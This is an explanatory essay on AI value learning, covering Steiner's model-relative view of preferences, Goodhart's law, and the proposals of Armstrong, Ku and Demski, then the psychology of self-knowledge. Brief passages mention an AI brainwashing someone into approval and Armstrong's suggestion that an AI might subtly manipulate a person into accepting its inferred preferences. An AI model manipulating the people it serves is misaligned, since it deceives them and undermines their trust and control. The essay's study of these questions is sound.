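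Steiner thinks that training for predictive accuracy wouldn't produce this model. He doubts that training for efficiency would either, since people's own theories of psychology have changed over the centuries. He concludes that the AI will need information from humans about how they understand one another.

Steiner first hoped to extract something simpler from value learning, like a utility function, for a separate planning program to use. He came to think this was impractical. People care about how long things last and how they change, so the function would have to score whole histories of the world, and nobody could compute or store it. A planner would have to keep going back to the compressed version, which is the model of the person and her umwelt. What the AI learns from people might also change how it handles evidence about their values, or how it makes decisions. In that case, he thinks,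 the whole AI is the model of what people want, with no separate part that contains the values.

This is one of the few points on which Steiner differs from Armstrong. He considers their views very similar, and credits Armstrong with the idea that people's preferences are under-defined and that it is all right to settle on something that seems good to us. But he says Armstrong is keener to build imperfect models of people with the tools now available. According to one commenter, Armstrong also wants to end up with a utility function, because an AI that maximises one has no reason to change its own goals.

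### Two bananas

If wants exist only within models, we need a way to tell good models from bad ones. Steiner first tries to do this with what he calls a competent preference. A person competently prefers two bananas to one if modelling him as an agent with that preference helps predict what he does across a wide range of situations. If his answer changes with the wording of the question, or with the order in which he hears the arguments for and against bananas, the preference is incompetent, even if he states it sincerely.

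A competent preference can be small. Steiner compares it to the ideal gas law, which describes some gases well under some conditions and doesn't try to explain the rest of physics. He suggests measuring competence as

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

and counting only agent-shaped models. With invented numbers, suppose that "she wants to smoke" saves 300 bits in predicting the smoker's next few hundred choices and takes 40 bits to describe, so it scores 260. "She wants to stop but gives in to cravings" also predicts the course fee and the promises she makes in the morning. It saves 340 bits but takes 100 to describe, so it scores 240.

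When a reader asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference, Steiner raised a possible objection. If a man only ever gets one banana, "he wants two, except when the AI gives him one" might seem to predict the number he gets better than "he wants two". An AI could then hardly ever violate his preference. Steiner answers that the model has to predict how the man behaves, not what he gets. A man who has only ever had one banana at a time may still look around for another, and the hypothesis that he wants two explains why.

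The measure works well when nearly every good model agrees. Dolphin trainers once gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought up from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Assuming that the trainers wanted a clean pool predicts their behaviour far better than assuming that they wanted a pool full of scraps. Steiner calls this a one-sided competent preference, and he thinks most familiar stories about Goodhart's law depend on one.

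But he doesn't think competence is enough. He admits that the set of agent-shaped models is "somewhat magical", meaning that it should be possible to define but he doesn't know how. The model also needs a sensible list of what the person could have done. Steiner could physically make the movements that would cure cancer, and he doesn't make them, but that isn't evidence that he likes cancer.

Competent preferences can also conflict. Someone may want both to eat bacon and to stay slim, and an observer needs both wants to predict his breakfasts. Competence measures how useful a preference is to the predictor, which is different from how important it is to the person. In the smoker's case, 20 bits would settle the question in favour of the cigarettes, and how much she cares about stopping would count only as far as it showed in her behaviour. Steiner does doubt, however, that a preference that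 is worthless for predicting a person can be very important to that person.

The hardest cases for the measure are proposals that people can't judge competently. Suppose an AI recommends that everyone have their minds copied into computers by a process that destroys their brains. Similar people might disagree about this, and one person might give different answers after reading the same books in a different order. No competent preference counts against the plan, but many people would still feel that something had gone wrong. Steiner thinks they are reacting to how the AI reached its recommendation, because they don't trust it to have interpreted them, or settled the conflicts among their wishes, in a way they would accept.

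### Sugar and dancing

These are meta-preferences, and the AI needs them even to understand ordinary remarks. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day in large chunks, such as a dance, a bus ride or an evening of computer games. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. Each statement is true in its own model, but neither model provides a way to work out how much sugar is worth an evening of dancing.

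An AI that wrongly weighed Steiner's preference for dancing against his preference for sugar might keep him at home, continually eating sugar. To Steiner, it is obvious that he shouldn't live like this. The mistake could be explained as bad weighing of the two preferences, or as the result of using a model of him too simple to include a preference against living this way. But he doesn't want the AI to use the most detailed model available, because a detailed enough model might imply that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics. So the AI needs to know how he wants to be modelled before it can choose between dancing and eating sugar on his behalf.

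People express preferences about how they want to be read all the time, as when they call a habit an addiction or a bias. The smoker does this when she says that the cigarette after an argument doesn't count. Steiner wants the AI to infer these meta-preferences from people's words and acts, as it infers other preferences, so her statement is evidence but doesn't settle the matter. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, he calls his view "almost aggressively third-person." The smoker can tell any story about herself, but an AI should give it weight only so far as the facts support it. An observer still does the interpreting, and part of its task is to find out which interpreter the person would accept.

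Like other preferences, meta-preferences apply to a limited range of cases and can conflict with one another. The smoker may want her doctor to treat her as someone with a dependency and her colleagues to treat her as someone with a habit. Steiner expects people to have opinions about small features of models rather than about every possible model, much as someone can want to stay healthy without having a view about everything else in life. He also accepts that the procedure is partly circular, since an AI needs some way of modelling people before it can learn how they want to be modelled.

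Acting on meta-preferences is harder than stating them. A language model can easily describe how a person would like an AI to see her, but when Steiner wrote the sequence, he worried that it would be hard for such a model to change its own representation of her to match.

### Goodhart's law without true values

The usual version of Goodhart's law compares a measure, U, with what someone really wants, V. In value learning, V would be a person's true values and U what an AI has learned about them. The two will never match exactly, and the harder the AI optimises U, the more likely it is to reach an outcome that scores badly on V. Steiner calls this "Absolute Goodhart". It makes value learning look hopeless, because anything an AI learns about a person's values is only a measure of them.

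Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this reasoning proves too much. Turner thinks that if he became extremely intelligent, he would still do well by his brother, even though his idea of what his brother values isn't exact. He also expects that his brother, given the same power, would make a future containing a great deal that Turner values. Both predictions would have to be wrong if small errors in a model of someone's values were always fatal.

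Turner accepts the statistics behind the worry. He imagines a raffle where the winner can choose either a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each, but judges the widgets badly, with errors whose standard deviation is 4. Each widget has only about a 1 per cent chance of looking better than the book. With 300 widgets, at least one almost certainly will, and the winner may well choose it. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. But Turner says he wouldn't try to help his brother by rating a trillion possible futures and choosing the one with the top score, since he already knows this is a bad way to decide.

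Some of his readers were less sure about the brothers. One replied that Turner would correct himself if he noticed that he was going against his brother's wishes, but that whatever did the noticing could be fooled too. Another thought that most people in history, given such power, would have made their families miserable out of love and superstition. (Turner has since called his presentation somewhat confused.)

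The brothers' case is easier to explain if neither of them ever had an exact target to hit. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner describes the aim of value learning as landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us." Turner's brother's idea of what Turner values has probably been inside that blob for years. He uses the same concepts as Turner, and when he gets something wrong, he is corrected in ordinary conversation. An AI could have a more accurate model of Turner in most respects and still lack the shared concepts and the regular correction.

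Steiner's "Relative Goodhart" keeps Goodhart's law but changes what it compares. One model of a person's values replaces U, and other reasonable models replace V, especially those that people find obvious when they talk the matter over. In this version, making the world extremely good by one interpretation of what people want often makes it bad by others. An AI acting on "she wants to stop smoking" could succeed completely by moving the smoker to an island without shops, which would be a disaster by almost every other reasonable reading of her. Nobody has to know her true values to see the problem. Steiner thinks this makes it more tractable, because researchers can compare models with one another but not with true values they don't have.

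### Is it only hard to find them?

Steiner listed the choices an observer must make, such as which physical system counts as the person and what to do when she says different things at different times, and pointed out that different choices give different results. One commenter objected that this shows only that true values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. He agreed that in a trivial sense people have no true values, since no model of a person as an agent fits perfectly. The interesting claim would be that no model fits well enough, and he found no argument for that. He added that it makes sense to assume true values when arguing that value learning is dangerous, because if optimising a measure goes wrong even when there are true values to aim at, it would hardly be easier without them.

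Steiner answered that his main target was the assumption that people have a utility function and that one can judge an AI by comparing its results with it. He wanted a way to talk about an AI's failures without such a standard. The commenter thought he was calling the standard wrong but arguing only that it was hard to use, and Steiner accepted that he needed to be clearer. His final post relies more on an argument about the brain. If someone could know a brain's exact state and still draw different conclusions about what its owner wants, he argues, the feeling that there must be one right answer is no foundation for an AI. This argument supports designing an AI without relying on true values more than it supports denying that they exist.

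Steiner also wrote that even the line he draws between his real values and his biases is messy. Another critic suspected that it only seemed messy because Steiner didn't understand people well enough. He argued that the value of a nail looks complicated, but a competitive market in which makers have reputations will produce valuable nails, and economists can describe such a market in clean mathematics. He thought there might be an equally clean way to pick out what people value, even if nobody has found it. As a student, the critic had thought biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he was wrong.

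Steiner replied that a nail factory's revenue stops tracking the quality of its nails if the owner becomes clever enough. The critic answered that he had meant the whole market, and that the mathematics also shows when it will fail. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies motivation in the brain, sided with Steiner. He expects scientists to work out how a brain forms its preferences, but he thinks people will still have to decide what an AI should do about preferences that conflict or depend on false beliefs. For example, doing whatever the person will approve of in hindsight isn't a safe rule, because the AI could brainwash him into approving.

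Byrnes suggested that almost everything in Steiner's account could be said more simply without the word "model", by saying that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by killing one, Byrnes wants both to save lives and not to kill anybody. He compared this to a mind made up of "subagents", each with its own goal.

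Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but thought the comparison with subagents was fairly superficial. A person sometimes acts like several agents, for example when he hides the biscuits from himself or promises himself a treat for doing the washing-up. But Steiner doesn't bargain with himself over his preferences about the trolley. He won't push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. We can also describe a thermostat in several ways without supposing that it contains rival parties. People who talk about subagents usually mean a couple of dozen fairly distinct ones, whereas Steiner imagines something like 10,000 overlapping models.

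Byrnes answered that he had only meant to point out a parallel between asking how an AI will model people and asking how motivation works in the brain. For many purposes his way of speaking is enough. The smoker's craving and her wish to stop, for example, are clearly two preferences. But how an AI separates preferences matters when it adds them up. "She wants a cigarette", "she wants nicotine" and "she wants a break" may be three preferences or three descriptions of the same one. If the AI weighs each of them against her wish to stop, it may be counting one want three times.

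### Ten models and a strange meal

Steiner thinks people have a meta-preference for caution that would help an AI handle such disagreements. They would rather the AI kept the world within the domain of validity of their preferences. A model can come with stated limits, such as not using Newton's mechanics above a tenth of the speed of light. Steiner prefers instead to start with many reasonable models of a person and define the domain as the situations in which the models roughly agree about what she wants. The less they agree, the less the AI should trust any of them. If two models give opposite accounts of what she wants in some situation, that situation is outside the domain, even if the models always predict the same behaviour.

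His example is an AI that looks for the best possible meal using ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary meal 7. The AI's choice depends on how it combines the ratings.

| How the AI combines the ratings | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
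| Lowest rating | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Average minus the standard deviation | −197.6 | 7 | Ordinary |

The average for the strange meal is (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8. The standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings spread around that average, is 299.4. For the ordinary meal it is 0, because the models all give it the same rating. Subtracting even a third of the standard deviation from each average is enough to make the AI choose the ordinary meal.

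Taking the lowest rating is the safer rule, but it lets one model's low rating rule out any option. If nine models rate a new Ethiopian restaurant 9 and one rates it 3, the restaurant scores 3 and the diner always eats the ordinary meal. A penalty for disagreement between the models can be less strict. The restaurant's average is 8.4 and its standard deviation is 1.8, so if the AI subtracts half the standard deviation, the restaurant scores 7.5 and beats the ordinary meal, while the strange meal still scores about −48.

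Steiner says that averaging would be the right rule if exactly one of the ten models were true and the AI didn't know which. If each were equally likely, there would be a one in ten chance that the meal really was worth 1,000. Refusing it would be like refusing a one in ten chance of a huge prize because the other nine outcomes were nearly worthless. The AI should then revise the odds as evidence came in and go by the average, and disagreement between the models would be no reason for extra caution. But Steiner thinks there is no hidden fact for the tenth model to be right about. When one reasonable model gives a wildly high rating and the rest don't, he takes this as a sign that the idea of what the person wants no longer applies to that meal.

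The first commenter's objection matters most here, because if people do have true values that are merely hard to infer, Steiner's argument against averaging fails. But someone who believes in true values doesn't have to order the strange meal. She can give the tenth model less weight, perhaps because no meal has ever been nearly that good, and if she thinks its chance of being right is below about one in 200, averaging favours the ordinary meal too. She can also allow for the optimiser's curse, since a search through thousands of meals will tend to find the ones that some model overrates. Steiner agreed in a comment that correcting for this sensibly keeps an AI close to what it has evidence about. The two views differ on how the AI should act if it has no particular reason to distrust the tenth model.

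The calculation also assumes that all ten models use the same scale. If the tenth uses bigger numbers than the others, its 1,000 may mean no more than their 10. Dividing all its ratings by 100 would give the strange meal an average of 2.8 and the ordinary one about 6.3, and even an AI that took averages would order the ordinary meal. Steiner notes that comparing preferences across models is an open problem. Until someone solves it, an AI can't be sure whether two models differ in their preferences or only in their scales.

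### How far from home?

The same caution seems to have greater drawbacks when the choice is about the future of civilisation. One reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, and that people want advanced AI partly to invent things nobody has seen. An AI that kept to situations where all reasonable models agreed might have refused to introduce the telephone. Steiner doesn't rule out large changes, and says that avoiding them altogether would be a serious loss for anyone hoping to transform the galaxy. But he thinks a trustworthy AI would choose to avoid the very strange situations, where models of people stop agreeing. He wouldn't trust his own judgement of them either, especially if someone had picked them to confuse him.

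Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, argues that we lose nothing by avoiding futures that are wonderful by one model of us but make no sense by the others. On his view, such a future isn't a paradise that we are too limited to appreciate. Armstrong had written that an "indescribable hellworld", a terrible world in which nobody can point to anything wrong however closely they look, is implausible, and Steiner argues that there are no indescribable heavenworlds either. A commenter called this a gross overcorrection. He agreed that doubts about a model give nobody a reason to think a strange world is good, but thought that some worlds could lie beyond the point where our models stop working, so that we couldn't describe them either way. Steiner's claim does seem too strong if it covers anything people might come to value after a long series of small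 steps, each of which they understood at the time. For example, a medieval farmer's models of himself would probably have conflicted wildly about a life spent writing software.

### What Steiner leaves unsolved

Steiner is frank that none of this is a design for an AI. He ends the sequence with a list of problems that he considers hard but not impossible:

- How to make an AI's world-model contain agent-shaped models of people, or find such models inside a large one that also contains a great deal else.
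- How to represent preferences so that the AI can compare them across models that divide up the world differently.
- How to draw out people's meta-preferences and turn them into changes in the way the AI learns values.
- How simple the AI can be at the start and still learn that humans are the things whose values it should learn.
- What kind of feedback the AI will need from people, and how to make it practical for them to give it.
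- How the AI should use the values it infers when it makes plans, and how to keep its planning consistent when its actions can affect its own hardware.

The problem of agent-shaped models comes before most of the others. An AI needs models of the smoker as someone who wants things before it can ask which of them she would accept, and Steiner has no general method for producing such models.

The gym example also illustrates the problem about planning. An AI that understands the gym only as Steiner does can plan about as well as he can, by checking the opening hours and packing his shoes. Its predictive world-model would let it plan far better, perhaps by predicting from the traffic and the weather that the gym will be empty at four. But that model may not represent the gym as a gym at all, so the AI has to translate between the model and Steiner's understanding.

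## Where does such an AI start, and is the procedure circular?

An AI that follows Steiner's plan has to find out how the smoker wants to be interpreted. Its only evidence is more of what she says and does, which it also has to interpret. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen points out a general version of this problem. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, so it is unclear how any system could learn its final values. Steiner runs into the same difficulty in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences* (2020). He wants an AI to use whichever model of humans is "the one humans think is best", but the AI can only find out what they think by consulting a model of them.

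The difficulty affects even the plain statement that a smoker wants to quit. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk, Steiner gives three things this could mean: that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking if offered one, that she has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways, or that, if she were training a very powerful AI, she would change its code so that it didn't count smoking as one of her real preferences. Steiner thinks these have a pattern in common but no shared essence. A smoker could talk about quitting every day and still not take the pill, so an AI trying to learn her view of her own smoking must first decide which of these to look at.

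### Weighing words against conduct

Suppose an AI weighs two kinds of evidence about the smoker, giving her words a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and her conduct a weight of 1 − w. To choose w by her own standard, it looks for evidence of how she wants to be read. She says, "Go by what I tell you and ignore what I do." But she has stopped calling the friend who took her at her word and hid her lighter. She spends her Sundays with her brother, who passes her the packet when he sees her glance at it. Going by her words, w should be 1, but her conduct suggests that it should be 0.

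If each source votes with its current weight, the new weight is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

An AI that starts at 0.8 stays there, and so does one that starts at 0.3. Each can truthfully report that it consulted the woman and that she confirmed its way of interpreting her. If the AI instead follows only the heavier source, it goes to 1 if it starts above 0.5 and to 0 if it starts below. The evidence doesn't determine the starting value in either case, so the same woman may get gum from one AI and cigarettes from another.

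This happens because each source supports giving itself all the weight. Suppose instead that she says people should mostly go by her words, which the AI records as a weight of 0.9 on her words, and that her conduct suggests 0.2, because she did thank the friend a week later. If the AI averages these two figures using its current weights, with w on her words and 1 − w on her conduct, the new weight on her words is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.7w. An AI that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.27, 0.39 and 0.47. One that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.83, 0.78 and 0.75. With more rounds, both approach two thirds, the only weight this rule leaves unchanged.

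So a circular procedure can reach the same result from different starting points. But an AI that stops after three rounds still favours the smoker's conduct if it started at 0.1 and her words if it started at 0.9. If the AI uses only the source with more weight, it ends at 0.9 or 0.2, depending on where it started. The smoker didn't choose the voting rule or tell the AI that hiding from a friend and then thanking her counts as 0.2.

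Steiner suggests two ways to deal with the regress. One is to look for a fixed point, like the two thirds above. Here that would be a model of the person that yields the same model when the AI uses it to decide how to model her. The other is to stop after a few levels, as people do when they communicate. A driver who flashes his headlights to tell you to check yours relies on you to work out why he did it and to realise that he expected you to. Steiner counts four layers of people modelling each other in this exchange. The innermost can be very crude, because it only has to predict that he flashes when something is wrong with your lights.

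Steiner finds the second approach more promising, but he isn't sure it carries over to values. The driver holds all the layers in his head, and each contains a simpler one. With preferences about preferences, the person seems to sit inside a larger imagined person who judges how to model her, and that imagined person inside a still larger one. Steiner worries that this series grows without end. He also doubts that people have precise enough opinions at the higher levels, since nobody can hold a complete model of herself in her head and form a view of it.

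### Armstrong's order of combination

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, which he called version 0.9, avoids the loop by fixing the order of the steps in advance. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, he argues that an AI needs such a theory because, in extreme and unprecedented situations, what people say, what they do and what they later regret may all suggest different values. An AI would then need a method for choosing between its methods of inferring values, and Armstrong asks what criteria that method could use.

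His procedure starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within her own mental models between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather not cough like this in front of the children." The procedure ends with a single utility function for one person at about one moment.

| Step | What the AI does | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the smoker's partial preferences, partly by asking her brief hypothetical questions | Her concepts, but the designer decides that these comparisons count as preferences |
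| 2 | Works out what her concepts refer to, by finding what in the world varies with what happens in her head | The observer's |
| 3 | Groups similar preferences, extends them to new cases and puts them on one scale | The strength of each is hers; the scale and the extension are the observer's |
| 4 | Uses her preferences about preferences to raise or lower the weights of the others, from the highest level down | Her judgements, in the designer's order |
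| 5 | Lets her views about the procedure change how it combines the rest | Hers, within limits the designer sets |
| 6 | Adds everything up | The observer's |

The questions in the first step have to be short, because a long conversation could create preferences the person didn't have before. In the third step, the AI gives less weight to her preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven, hell or conscious plants. Armstrong notes that this caution is the designer's, since the person herself might feel completely certain about those preferences.

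The fourth step can reverse the result. Suppose her liking for cigarettes has a weight of 6 and her wish to live without them a weight of 4 (the numbers are invented). She also wishes that her cravings counted for less. At full strength, this wish would halve the 6 to 3, so the AI would help her stop. But one level higher, she distrusts her own high-minded resolutions, and this halves the effect of the wish. The 6 then falls by only a quarter, to 4.5, which is still more than 4, so the AI buys the cigarettes. The AI has to start at the highest level, because what it finds there determines how much the level below counts.

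To prevent loops, Armstrong lets each preference refer only to levels below its own. Without this rule, a wish for a simple moral system could keep strengthening itself, because the wish is itself simple. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it might undermine itself. "Go by what I tell you" is a view about the procedure, so the AI would use the standard method to weigh it against any opposing view in her head. Her conduct would count only if it came from some comparison in her mental models. The loop in the weighting example never starts, because the AI uses the standard method at this point even if her views contradict it.

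The designer therefore has a lot to get right. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, but people must build in the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combination. Armstrong hopes that many ways of filling in the details would avoid disaster, because a strong preference such as "don't kill everyone" would keep any of them from going that far wrong. This seems reasonable for disasters that everyone can recognise, but it doesn't help much with cases like cigarettes. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he later tried the procedure on an imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, which led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

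Steiner likes the outline better than most proposals, but he suspects that its steps leave the hardest problems unsolved. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he asks whether an AI could extract a partial preference, along with the mental model it belongs to, without already having an artificial intentional stance. If it couldn't, it would have to be good at interpreting people before the first step. He also compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, where researchers designed the features by hand but larger models with more computing power eventually did better.

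He also worries about the higher levels. People often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and Armstrong's AI takes such statements one at a time, without an explicit model of the person to keep them consistent. When a reader asked about people with terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may well be wise, but it means someone other than the person judges which of her meta-preferences are terrible.

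She may also reject the result. Armstrong thinks almost everyone is somewhat inclined to say no when a machine tells them what they really prefer, whatever it tells them. He suggests involving her in constructing the result and perhaps, if the designers are confident it is safe, having the AI subtly manipulate her towards accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let her change the result instead, since she would trust the AI less if she discovered the manipulation.

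### Ku's two stages

June Ku, who has a background in academic philosophy, wrote a complete procedure as a computer program called MetaEthical.AI. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku's introduction to the program, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Given these assumptions, the remaining problem is the philosophical one of how to work out what a person ought to do from a model of their brain.

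In the first stage, the AI attributes beliefs and values to the brain. It looks for a decision algorithm, which describes someone as having beliefs and preferences and choosing according to them. The algorithm must match the structure of the brain's causal processes, compress the person's behaviour as well as possible, and be as charitable to her as possible. These are all observer's standards, and Lewis's interpreter would recognise most of them. The requirement to match the brain would probably rule out the indifferent planner.

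In the second stage, the AI idealises her values by her own norms. It considers the many ways her life might go from here and combines the values she would have in each. It gives more weight to futures that better satisfy her own higher-order criteria for making decisions, provided they don't distort her values in unrelated ways. Suppose the smoker thinks people should make up their minds calmly, with the facts in front of them. A future in which she spends a quiet weekend reading about lung disease then counts for more than one in which an advertisement sways her after an argument. If another smoker thinks that nobody knows what she wants until she has lived with a choice for a year, the AI would weight her futures differently.

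Ku's second stage therefore relies heavily on the person's standard, but the AI only knows that standard through the first stage. Charity might lead the AI to credit the smoker with a norm of calm deliberation when her actual norm is closer to "do what my mother would have done". The AI would then carefully idealise her by a norm she doesn't hold. The observer also has to decide which distortions are unrelated.

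Ku sympathises with the worry that a program like this could be brittle. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku suggests having the AI check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the ethical theory in its program, and hopes the AI could eventually correct the theory. But the AI would presumably rely on its existing account of meaning to find out what people mean by "ought", so an error in that account could pass the check.

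The program also has to be given the possible outcomes. In *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, Ku says that the initial version takes the ontology of the world as given, perhaps from the AI's own world-model. The choice of outcomes matters when the program combines several people's values. A reader pointed out that the compromise can change when outcomes that everyone regards as the same are merged, so it might matter whether nicotine gum and nicotine patches count as one outcome or two.

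Nobody can run the program on a real brain. Ku says everything in it should be computable in principle, though in an absurd amount of time, except Kolmogorov complexity, which one could approximate. When Ku introduced the program, about 42 per cent of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. The program is useful because a critic can point to the line of code where an assumption enters, which is harder to do with Lewis's idea of what Karl ought to want.

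### Demski's correctable levels

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, wants to avoid any fixed stage that a person can't correct. He calls the problem "learning normativity", and his main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes, so a child who copied everything would copy those too. Nobody can tell the child all the rules, because nobody knows them, and people's judgements about what is correct are sometimes wrong. Yet nearly everyone learns the language, and some use it better than their teachers.

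Value learning usually moves the specification problem up a level. Programmers who can't specify what the smoker wants can have the AI learn it from her feedback, but then they must specify how to interpret the feedback. If the AI learns that too, they must specify how it learns to do so. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes that an AI should learn at all of these levels and treat no feedback at any level as certain.

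The smoker might correct such an AI like this:

- "Don't buy any cigarettes this week."
- "When I say 'never again' after an argument, I don't mean never."
- "You're too quick to decide I didn't mean something, just because I had one bad evening."

She could be mistaken each time, so the AI should be able to go back and reinterpret what she said. She can also object to how it reached a correct conclusion. Perhaps it worked out from her pulse that she wanted to be alone on Tuesday, and she doesn't want it to use her pulse that way. Demski calls this process-level feedback.

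People run out of things to say after a few levels, so Demski wants the AI to carry lessons from one level to another. If it learns that she exaggerates when she is angry, this should affect how it interprets both "never again" and "stop second-guessing me."

The person can apply her own standard at every level here by correcting the AI. The observer's standard enters through whatever decides how far a correction spreads. After the remark about her pulse, the AI might stop using her pulse, stop using all medical data, or stop guessing her moods. Demski accepts that "we can't avoid all assumptions". He is mainly trying to remove one kind, the exact measure of success that designers give a learning system. Designers intend it as a rough guide to what is good, but the system treats it as exact.

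The technical difficulty is similar to the one in the weighting example. If a separate part of the AI evaluates the rest, nothing corrects that part. So Demski wants the AI's hypotheses to evaluate one another and themselves. The AI's trust in a hypothesis can then depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. A new observation would change its trust in some hypotheses, and therefore how much weight it gave their evaluations of others. He says it is quite unclear how this should work, and that it seems to conflict with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

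Demski's first attempt uses quantilizers, which are programs that rank a set of fairly safe options and pick at random from the top few per cent. They avoid always taking the top option because the ranking may be wrong. In his version, quantilizers also choose the ranking, the safe options and the percentage for other quantilizers, and the process repeats until another round makes no difference. He notes that many such stopping points exist, some crazy, and that the mixture of programs at the start determines which one the process reaches. The AI therefore has to learn from people's feedback which starting mixture is right.

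Demski found two serious faults in this design. The rule for turning feedback into changes is fixed, so the AI can't properly reinterpret what people told it. Harmful programs in the starting mixture could also plant subtle errors in the next generation and then disappear, so people would find nothing to correct. He has continued the work in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*.

One critic doubted that people can give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, since they often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case. The critic also thought the AI might not need to learn at every level, because an imperfect way of interpreting feedback could be good enough if the AI had a decent grasp of what it means to be helpful. That seems plausible for most of the smoker's requests, but less so for the cigarettes, because the readings of her differ on whether buying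 them is helpful.

### Which starting points should matter?

Steiner accepts that the procedure is circular. "This is self-referential," he writes in *Goodhart: Endgame*. "I think that's acceptable." He thinks people can reasonably want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without a deep justification. He also points out that every value learner starts with an assumption that resembles a meta-preference, because somebody has to decide that it should learn the values of humans. An AI that took evolution as its target could study the same smoker and conclude that having only two children was a bigger problem than her smoking.

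Davidson's interpreter also has to start by assuming that a stranger is mostly right, so Steiner can fairly say that a value learner isn't unusual in needing a starting assumption. But that doesn't make every starting assumption equally good. The AIs that began at 0.8 and 0.3 are both self-consistent, yet the smoker still has reason to care which one does her shopping. Steiner can say that both AIs interpret her acceptably. Someone who believes that the smoker has true values will say that at least one of the AIs is wrong and can't discover this.

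The opposite problem is that the procedure may preserve too little of the person's starting point. In his talk, Steiner compares someone who follows her meta-preferences to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still recognisably human, with somewhat changed and perhaps slightly more consistent preferences. Or it may reach the Mississippi and flow out to sea. The sea stands for a dull state where many different agents end up, with little trace of where they started.

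Armstrong gives examples of how this could happen in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*. People who pursue pleasure to its limit become lotus-eaters. Minds running on computers might gradually give up their identities to stay competitive. In another of his stories, a somewhat altruistic being improves itself through a series of rational steps and ends up destroying all life. Since human values are under-determined, he worries that the outcome may depend on where the process stops. His research agenda limits this danger by working from the person's preferences at roughly one point in time. He admits that many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, and that he hasn't fully worked out how to allow for it.

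Armstrong noted that if a process of reflection has only a few possible end points, the process influences the outcome more than people's starting values do. Another commenter replied that having so few end points might also mean that objective morality exists. If everyone reached the same end point, an observer couldn't easily tell which explanation was right.

The result should depend as little as possible on the AI's initial way of reading people, but a great deal on the other starting point, the person herself. In the example where both AIs ended up at two thirds, their starting weights didn't affect the result, which came from the smoker's words and conduct. A woman whose words and conduct suggested 0.6 and 0.1 would have ended up at 0.2. The procedure's agreement with itself would have been worthless if it had given both women the same weight whatever they said or did.

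Designers could test for this by running a procedure from several starting points on the same person, and then on different people. If different starting points give different answers about the same person, the AI has left something like Steiner's domain of validity and should be careful. The AIs that started at 0.8 and 0.3 disagree about the cigarettes, but both would book the smoker's next dental appointment, because she asks for one every six months and always turns up.

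## How well do people judge what they and others want?

A procedure that relies on what the smoker says can only be as accurate as her knowledge of herself. If she judges her own wants poorly, an AI might do better to ask her friends, who know her well and have less reason to flatter her. Psychologists have tested both kinds of judgement and found that neither is very accurate.

### The reasons people give

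In the 1970s, two psychologists laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned the position. When the interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

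In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this study and similar ones to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, someone who explains a choice infers what would plausibly cause it rather than observing what did. Her explanation is right when the real cause is a plausible one, but she misses unlikely causes such as the position of a stocking.

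In another of their studies, 152 students read a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved they were. But 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. The students explaining their own reactions were no more accurate than those who were guessing. If the smoker says she smokes because of stress, she may be applying the same theory of smoking that her sister would.

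The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought was expected of them. It also objects that agreement between participants and observers can't show that participants lack access to their own minds, since both could be right. There has also been little replication. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued it.

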